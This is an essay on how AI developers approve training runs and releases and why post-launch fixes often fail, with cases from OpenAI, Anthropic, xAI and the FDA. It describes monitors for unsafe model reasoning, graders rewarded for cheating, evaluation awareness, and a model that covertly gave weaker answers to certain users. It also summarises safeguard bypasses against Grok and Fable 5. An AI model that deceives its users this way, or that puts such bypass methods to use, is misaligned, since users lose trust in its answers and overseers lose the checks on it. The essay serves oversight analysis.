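The team that wants to start or continue a training run first writes a safety case. It explains how the team will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, confine it, and monitor it. The training part includes checking that the automated graders don't reward a model for cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets levels at which this would block the run.

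Another team member then writes a dissenting report, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by the Chinese financial journalist 卜. The dissenter looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. 卜 doesn't make clear whether the dissenter comes from the team that wants the run. This matters because a colleague on the same project may know its weak points best but also has to keep working with the people they criticize.

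The safety case next goes to several senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, so the others cannot outvote the head of safety. OpenAI would also show its safety cases to internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check them. It would have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone found a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw.

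Separate vetoes help most when the reviewers think independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous run. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If all three rely on the same misleading test result, they will tend to miss the danger together, and the chance could fall towards 50 per cent. The dissenting report is therefore useful, since it gives a second account of the evidence to people who would otherwise read only the training team's.

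OpenAI also wants to hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the head of research and the vice-president for research as examples of these leaders. Both posts are also on the list of people with a veto, so the executive responsible for a run may also be one of its reviewers, and is unlikely to veto a run they have sponsored. In practice, the check would then come mainly from the head of safety and the chief scientist.

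Neither Chinese report mentions whether Altman could overrule a veto. OpenAI is still implementing the guidelines and expects to change them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the approach would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully and earnestly carried it out.

### Moving a model into use

The main source for the later stages is OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November 2026. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, to determine whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will have access to.

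The evidence has to change as the model moves from research into internal use. During research, OpenAI assumes it cannot fully rely on the model to behave well, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs access to real systems, so sandboxes offer less protection. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls built around it, and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Before deployment, it checks how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, because a model that passes its other tests may still be hard to supervise.

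The new statement extends the 2025 framework by requiring a review before internal use. The framework covered internally deployed agents only if they substantially advanced the state of the art, although it also required safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with high cyber ability. The new statement is looser about who takes part. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards of a covered deployment. The wording may just be careless, but an employee who wanted to skip the group for a minor model could cite it as justification.

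The September vetoes don't apply to these later reviews. The chief scientist could stop a training run alone, but could only advise Altman against launching the finished model. OpenAI has therefore given its staff the strongest right of refusal during training, when no customer is waiting. The Hugging Face incident gave it good reason to protect training, but pressure to ship is greatest just before a launch, when only Altman and the board's committee can refuse. OpenAI can still hold back a model through this process, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

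### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until February 2026, staff compiled reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision and settled any questions about deployment. The officer's job was to see that the company followed its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He had the standing to argue with the chief executive, but as a co-founder he also had a large personal interest in the company's success.

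Version 3.0 replaced that policy, and later revisions gave a larger role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under version 3.2, introduced in April 2026, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The company's published summary of these changes does not mention any power for the trust to stop a release.

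The power over reviewers is still useful, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. But Risk Reports follow their own timetable, so an outside review may well finish after customers have started using the model. The trust's strongest power is its say over who sits on the board. It could eventually replace directors who ignored serious warnings, but not nearly soon enough to affect a launch scheduled for next week. Anthropic has also given employees more ways to report possible violations of the policy, and lets them make informal inquiries first.

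Under the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous ability will become generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case adequate. Google has several internal councils that could fill this role, and an outsider can't tell from that phrase which one would decide on a particular model or who sits on it.

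Meta described a more conventional management process in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Research and product teams assess the evidence, with reviewers from other disciplines where needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires further mitigations or approves the release. Meta did not say which executives belong to that team. Neither company seems to give its parent's board a role in individual release decisions, so a safety reviewer who was overruled inside the company would have no obvious place to appeal.

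### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, measured how much of this the developers put in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

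They judged the frameworks against one model of a go/no-go rule. A company first sets the greatest risk it will tolerate, as a probability and severity of harm. It then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of control. If the danger reaches a set level, the control must reach a set level too, and if it can't, the company pauses development or deployment. The one-in-a-hundred limit in the invented case would be the required level of control in such a pair.

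| Dimension | Median score | Highest score any company could reach by copying its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate, since most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A go/no-go rule that relies on such a word can't settle a disagreement about a release. Most companies also qualified important actions, including pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or who could veto it.

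Governance had the widest gap between common and best practice. The median company scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Only Anthropic documented such a post in detail, scoring 75 per cent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could fix much of this by copying one another, and naming a decision-maker requires no advance in AI research.

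Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, and a company that ignored its own precise policy would score well. The scores also predate the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Anthropic. It may be somewhat unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of aviation, as the researchers partly acknowledge. But immature science is least convincing as an excuse when a policy doesn't name the person who can refuse a release, because whether it names someone is a question of fact.

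### Matching the signature to the risk

At the US Department of Defense, the higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, which together give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Someone with the right authority must formally accept the risk before the department exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. Under the department's acquisition rules, the manager of a weapons programme can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the military service's top acquisition official.

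The manager who has promised to deliver an aircraft on time can't approve its worst hazards alone. Because a hazard's rating determines who has to sign, engineers have a reason to rate hazards carefully, and managers have a reason to argue for lower ratings. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. That person may have to fly the aircraft, so they have a strong reason to ask what could go wrong.

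OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at higher capability thresholds, but its 2025 framework leaves the final decision with the same leadership at every level. Altman could designate someone else to accept a severe risk just as he could a moderate one. If authority depended on the size of the risk, he might let the head of safety accept small risks but would need the board committee's agreement for the largest. A change in rating alone could then change who decides. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, such a rule could have required a new sign-off from someone more senior.

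Developers couldn't copy the military scale directly. Its top severity category starts at a single death or a loss of ten million dollars, so a fatal accident and a pandemic would fall in the same category. The probabilities are also much harder to estimate for a new AI model than for a hydraulic pump. And a more senior official is not necessarily more independent, because the service's acquisition chief also wants the aircraft to fly, just as a chief executive wants the model released.

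### Whether an employee's veto can hold

A head of safety with a veto is usually still an employee. The chief executive can appoint, pay, assess and dismiss that person, and may be the one who most wants the launch. In the invented case, suppose the head of safety refuses the launch on the 15th, the developer retrains the model for six weeks, and nobody uses it to break into a network. The company can count the sales it lost, but it cannot know whether the veto prevented an attack. At the next performance review, even an honest manager might therefore conclude that the head of safety was too cautious.

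OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by holding the leaders of a training run accountable for incidents, which gives them a reason to listen to objections before something goes wrong. But incidents are rare and delays are certain, so an executive could reasonably expect repeated delays to harm their career more than incidents would. The incentive would be better balanced if the company also treated a veto as good work when someone with no stake in the schedule judged it well argued.

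Recent events at OpenAI suggest how strong the pressure to ship on time can be. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time, according to the New York Times story in DT Next. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such reports seriously. The two employees could only warn the executives, but with a veto they could have stopped the tests, and the executives would have had to persuade, openly override or replace them.

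In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had raised concerns internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, seeing that a company can dismiss its critics for reasons outsiders can't check can make a colleague with a veto more careful about using it.

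An employee's veto still has some force. Vetoing a run leaves a record, and a chief executive who soon afterwards removes the employee who vetoed it will have to explain why to the board, the remaining staff and perhaps the press. Skilled safety researchers can also find other jobs, and some object publicly when they leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in protest that autumn. A veto holder who is willing to resign is harder to pressure, but a company's safety procedure can't depend on that willingness.

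Robinson argued that the remedy had to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, to a change of culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi largely agreed, arguing that determined people can game any rule, but also wanted better rules and laws. The September procedure shows why both culture and rules matter. A dissenter who expects to be punished can write a mild report, the training team can answer it in a paragraph, and three reviewers can approve the run, all without anyone breaking a rule.

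The members of the Safety and Security Committee are in a stronger position to refuse a release than any employee. Altman doesn't set their bonuses and can't dismiss them on his own, and OpenAI would have to answer to two attorneys general if it ignored their decision to halt a release. But they are further from the work and may not hear of a problem until after a launch. OpenAI could keep them better informed by sending them the dissenting reports unedited, and by requiring one for every major release as well as every training run.

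## Why fixes promised for after launch often fail

A reviewer who has doubts about a release but can't refuse it will often settle for a deferred mitigation, a promise to fix the problem after launch. This appeals to both sides because the product team keeps its date and the reviewer gets a commitment, but people outside the company bear the risk until the problem is fixed.

Developers put off several kinds of work, and each has its own weakness.

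| Kind of fix | What the developer does | Where it tends to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to the model | Retrains the model so that it behaves differently | Takes weeks and can change other behaviour |
| Filter | Adds or adjusts a program that blocks certain requests or answers | Misses requests unlike those it learned from, and blocks some harmless ones |
| Added monitoring | Looks for misuse in logs or live traffic | Often finds harm only after it has begun |
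| Document to follow | Publishes test results or a system card later | Lowers no risk by itself |
| Later limit on access | Removes a function or restricts it to certain users | Angers people who already rely on it |

A promise of "stronger safeguards after launch" could mean retraining, monitoring or a document, so a reviewer should ask which one the company is offering. Monitoring is a weak substitute for retraining if a single successful misuse would do serious damage. A document may be enough if the only problem is that outsiders can't yet check the company's tests.

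Companies rarely publish the promises they make to their own reviewers, so most of the public cases concern faults that were discovered, or at least became public, after launch. These cases are still good evidence, because a reviewer who lets a fix wait until after launch is relying on how the company will behave then.

### The case for releasing and correcting

Developers have a serious argument for launching before they have solved every problem. OpenAI has long called its version *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models in steps, watching how people use them, and improving the safeguards with what it learns. The argument rests on four premises:

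1. Some harms appear only in use.
2. Someone will notice them.
3. The developer can reverse them.
4. The developer will act.

Use reveals harms that testing misses. Suppose a fault appears at random in one of every 100,000 conversations. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. A popular chatbot handles that many in well under a minute. Users also try things that testers don't think of. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers still found a way around the safeguards.

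But this premise only justifies releasing a model with faults that nobody has found. In the invented case, the tester found the fault on the 6th. A launch might teach the company how often people exploit it, but the company already knows that the fault exists and roughly how to fix it, so an executive could not justify the launch by saying that "we learn from deployment."

Whether anyone notices a harm depends a good deal on who suffers it. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard. When a user appeared to be working on building frontier AI, for example by trying to copy the model's abilities into a smaller one, the model gave a weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that developers found the behaviour within hours, and that Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever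 it happened. The company heard about it quickly because the people affected were paying customers with technical skill and large audiences.

Other harms produce no complaint. Someone who successfully uses a chatbot's help to break into a company's network has every reason to keep quiet, and the company may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The developer then has to rely on its own monitoring, which can have gaps. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

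Reversing a harm is usually harder than withdrawing a model. For example, taking down a sexualised image of a real person doesn't make the people who saw it forget it. The European Union banned AI tools that make such images without the person's consent after Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced them in huge numbers. When the ban took effect in December 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that removing such content after the harm was done was "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

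The premise that the developer will act is the hardest to judge in advance. Companies care about their reputation, their customers and the law, and they often fix things quickly. But they also have new products to build, and a fix may annoy users or cost money. A reviewer on launch day has to guess which of these concerns will matter more in two months.

Fixing a fault after launch can work. Suppose an update makes a chatbot irritatingly long-winded. The developer hosts the model, so it can change it for everyone at once. The fault does little damage each time, and it mostly affects users who can see it and complain. If an earlier version is ready and someone with the authority to restore it is watching the complaints, the company would be foolish to delay the release for months in case this happened.

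Correction after launch is unsuited to the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The user would hide what they were doing, and nobody could reverse an outbreak, so even a diligent developer would probably act too late. A company can therefore sensibly rely on later fixes for problems with its model's tone while refusing to rely on them for weapons risks.

### What eight weeks can cost

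People tend to judge a rare fault by its rate, which makes a short delay in fixing it sound harmless. The number of events can give a very different impression. As a hypothetical, take a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users who hold 10 conversations each, and the same fault in one of every 100,000 conversations:

- Conversations each week: 1.2 billion × 10 = 12 billion
- Faulty conversations each week: 12 billion ÷ 100,000 = 120,000
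- Faulty conversations over an eight-week delay: 120,000 × 8 = 960,000

A wrong date in 960,000 history answers may be tolerable. But if the fault is a dangerous dose of a medicine, and one user in a thousand acts on it, 960 people take that dose before the fix arrives. Each week of delay adds another 120,000 faulty conversations.

A temporary safeguard reduces the number of faulty answers that reach users more than a faster patch would. If a filter catches nine in ten faulty answers from launch day, the total over eight weeks falls to 96,000. Without a filter, the company would have to finish the patch in less than a week to do as well.

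Postponing the launch for eight weeks also deprives users of the new model's improvements, which could matter a great deal to some of them. If the old model has the same fault at the same rate, the delay prevents none of the 960,000 events. The reviewer therefore needs to know how much worse the new model is than the one people would otherwise use.

The calculation also depends on two assumptions that are often false: that the eight weeks start at launch, and that they end with a working fix for every user.

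### Copies out of reach, and prompts nobody reported

The image generator Stable Diffusion is an early example of users ignoring the repaired version of a model with published weights. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 after filtering explicit pictures out of the training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, which they already had on their own computers. A year later the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found suspected images of child abuse in the public data set behind version 1.5. It recommended that sites stop distributing models based on that version that lacked added safeguards. Sites could comply, but people who wanted to misuse the model could keep their copies.

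Even where the developer controls every copy, a patch may block little more than the prompts in the complaint. In March 2024, Microsoft blocked several prompts that had led its Copilot image tool to produce violent and sexual pictures. Shane Jones, an engineer at the company, had been warning about the tool since December. CNBC then tried other wording and found that the prompt "car accident" still produced pictures of pools of blood and mutilated faces.

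Fixes promised for after launch often fail partly because of how people report faults. A tester sends ten prompts that trigger the fault, an engineer makes sure those ten stop working, and the tracker lists the problem as solved. Someone still needs to check whether the fault itself is gone by writing new prompts that the engineer hasn't seen. This is preferably someone other than the engineer, who will tend to think of variants that the patch already covers.

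### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and wasn't just a tool for them. Others complained that the change had disrupted their routines, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Within three days of the launch, Sam Altman had promised to bring the model back for paying users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that OpenAI restored it within the week.

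Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's traits mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style. The style that made GPT-4o a questionable companion for lonely or distressed people was therefore also part of what they wanted to keep.

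OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and did not present the removal as a safety measure. It might not have restored the model if it had thought it dangerous. Still, the episode shows the pressure a company faces when it withdraws a model that people have grown attached to. The users who would object most loudly may be the ones most affected by the model's flaw, and they can cancel their subscriptions.

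The company then said it would decide when to retire GPT-4o by monitoring how many people used it, according to Fortune (2026). That rule is reasonable for an old product, but it would keep a faulty one in service for as long as many people were exposed to the fault.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI made its second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, giving two weeks' notice that the model would leave on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o after the first attempt because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and preferred the model's conversational style. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on any given day, The Decoder reports. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. They protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their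 custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could still reach it through the programming interface after it left ChatGPT.

Almost eight months passed between the model's first removal from ChatGPT and its last date there. A reviewer who accepts "we can always withdraw it" should ask how long withdrawing a model would take once people depend on it, and whether the company would follow through despite users' anger in the first week.

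### Losing leverage at launch

Before a launch, the product team needs the reviewer's approval, so engineers will work late to resolve an objection that is holding up the release. Once the product is out, the team no longer needs that approval, and the reviewer has to ask for the fix as a favour. The product already works well enough to sell, and the only threat the reviewer has left is to withdraw it from customers.

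To prepare for the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the staff on safeguards by borrowing from other teams, and teams that lend people generally want them back. The next launch also comes quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September, with Claude Opus 5 in between. If someone had promised on 9 June to retrain part of Fable 5 within six weeks, the work would have been due just as their colleagues were preparing to launch Opus 5. Anthropic kept improving Fable 5's safeguards, and there is no public sign that it neglected the older model. But a company with less staff or less interest in safety could easily fail to keep such a promise.

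xAI seems to have had very few people to begin with. Its safety team for Grok, which was supposed to prevent major harms, reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, as Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes from internal documents that The Washington Post described. She sets this against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. With a team that small, a promise to fix something after launch competes with every other problem the same two or three people have to handle.

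Promises also lapse when nobody has set a date or named an owner. Late model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter, were a common example in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later, after explaining that it considered the first release experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in late August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

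Each company had some excuse, since Google did publish and GPT-4.1 probably added little risk to what OpenAI already offered. But in 2023 both companies had told governments that they would publish reports on their significant new models, without saying by when. So Google was never officially late, and each company could decide for itself whether a release was exempt because it was "experimental" or not "frontier". Meanwhile, customers adopted the models without the information meant to help them decide. A promise that the head of safety would provide a model card on the day of general access would have been much harder to interpret loosely.

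### Grok's narrow fix

In late December 2025, people on Musk's social network X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. A user could reply to someone's picture with a short instruction, and Grok would publicly post an altered version. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively, including only images of women, and estimated 1.8 million, also in less than two weeks.

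Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. xAI first limited image editing to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the function in place. On 14 January, X's safety team announced a stronger fix, saying it had put in "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The team said this restriction applied to all users and that it would also block the generation of such images where they were illegal (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

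X's announcement covers the Grok account on X and, for the block by country, Grok as built into X. It does not mention the separate Grok app or include a promise to stop generating the images where they are legal. X never quite claimed to have solved the whole problem, but the announcement was easy to read that way, and officials generally welcomed it. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, called the measures "a welcome development" and kept its investigation open. The Washington Times (2026) wrote the day after the announcement that several reports suggested the fix wasn't working yet.

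Nine Reuters reporters then tested it, as the agency described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told Grok that the people in them had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

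| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. The lower rate in the second round may mean that xAI had improved something, but it could also be chance because there were so few prompts. The company didn't answer questions about changes. The public account on X had stopped producing the flood of images, which was a real gain because everyone could see them. But a user who wanted to humiliate a colleague could still use the chatbot to make an image privately.

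Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused. This weakens any defence of Grok based on learning from deployment. Other companies already had ways to prevent this harm, and a tester could have found Grok's fault in an afternoon with plain English prompts.

X's formal risk assessments would not have helped. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

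Outside pressure after the launch has been slow. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026 and was still gathering evidence when Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was last updated, on 14 October. The European Commission's separate investigation was still unfinished in December. But Ofcom also found that, under certain conditions, accounts that hadn't proved their users' age could still see pornography on X behind an age gate, and X changed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. The fault was specific and Ofcom could impose large fines, so X could gain very little by delaying. Reviewers inside a company can describe faults just as specifically, stating which product fails and under which conditions, and can keep the entry open until someone has retested the product under all of those conditions.

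### Why Fable 5 disappeared, and how it returned

Some fixes made after launch work. Rollbacks are often the quickest, because the developer already has the older version and knows how it behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days. Fixing Fable 5 was more complicated, because Anthropic had to build a new safeguard while the model was out of service.

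Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, AI Central reports. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By 9.59 pm that day, requests to either model returned an error.

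The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and concluded that the report was less alarming than it looked. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

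Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made Fable 5's much wider than in earlier launches. In its view, the Amazon technique reached only into the margin. Anthropic distinguishes such minor bypasses from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class.

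The company still built a fix, a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the report, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Lacsina notes in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that it lifted them after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Bove (2026) described the arrangement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI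 models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Unlike an ordinary deferred mitigation, the suspension kept anyone from using the faulty version while Anthropic worked on it, so by the earlier calculation the delay added no events. It also restored the leverage that a reviewer normally loses at launch, because Anthropic had an overwhelming commercial reason to finish quickly.

The government's suspension of the model was also a very expensive way to fix what may have been a small problem. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have switched to another model and lost nothing, so the suspension protected hardly anyone. The detailed public account of those tests comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards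 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

One problem was that nobody had agreed how to judge the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same. Such a scale could also help a release reviewer decide which faults can wait until after launch. But so far Anthropic has promised an immediate response only for the most severe class, such as a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and has given no deadlines for the rest.

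The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. One developer complained of getting a weaker model for twice the price, according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid*. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the classifier passed so many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those scores. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier to reduce such false alarms, and customers will push for that. But the 99 per cent figure applies to one technique and to the classifier as it stood at the end of June, so Anthropic would have to retest the technique, along with new variants, each time it loosens the classifier.

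## Promised fixes and waived launch conditions in other industries

AI developers seldom publish the promises they make at launch, so outsiders can't count how many they keep. Drug companies in the United States make some of their promises to a regulator, with deadlines, and government auditors have counted how many were late. NASA's handling of a known fault before it lost the space shuttle Challenger is also documented in great detail, because a presidential commission questioned the people who let the flights go ahead.

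### Drugs sold before the final proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or better. Under *accelerated approval*, the company only has to show an early effect, such as shrinking tumours, that makes a real benefit reasonably likely. In return, it must run a *confirmatory trial*, on a timeline agreed with the FDA, to check whether the benefit is real. Doctors can prescribe the drug in the meantime. The trial produces evidence rather than a fix, unlike most deferred mitigations, so a bad result protects patients only if the FDA or the company acts on it.

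*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers the 278 applications that the FDA's drug centre granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four applications had trials that were between 5 and almost 12 years late.

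The 35 late applications are a third of those with open trials, but only about an eighth of all 278. But the count understates lateness, because many of the open trials weren't due yet and trials that had finished late no longer appeared as incomplete. RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation, reported in 2023 on a study that found about half of confirmatory trials were late. An AI developer's list of open fixes would have the same problem, since it would leave out every fix that had arrived late.

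Some delays have ordinary causes, and BioPharma Dive named changes in the standard treatment and in a drug's ownership among the biggest. If a better treatment appears halfway through a trial, the researchers may be comparing the drug with something doctors no longer use. A company that buys a drug also takes on the promises its previous owner made.

Sales revenue probably contributes to the delays too. The inspector general estimated that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late applications, an average of about $1 billion per drug. Some of these drugs may work well, so the money was not necessarily wasted. But a company earning this much before its trial is finished has little commercial reason to hurry, especially if the results could end sales.

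Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that researchers advise doctors to treat a late confirmatory trial as a reason for caution, because the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their trials soonest. The same probably holds for AI fixes. If retraining was due in six weeks and hasn't worked after ten, the fault may be harder to remove than the reviewer believed when accepting the risk, and that decision should be reconsidered.

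Healio also described four cancer uses that lost their approval between 1 and 47 months after the first public report of negative results. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) looked at 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 63 per cent of them to regular approval, but only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. By that count, the agency gave full approval to roughly nine drugs without such a result, so a regulator can treat a promise as kept on weaker evidence than the public might expect.

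### Starting the trial before the sale

Congress changed the law in December 2022 to let the FDA require, "as appropriate", that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. Companies must also report their progress every six months.

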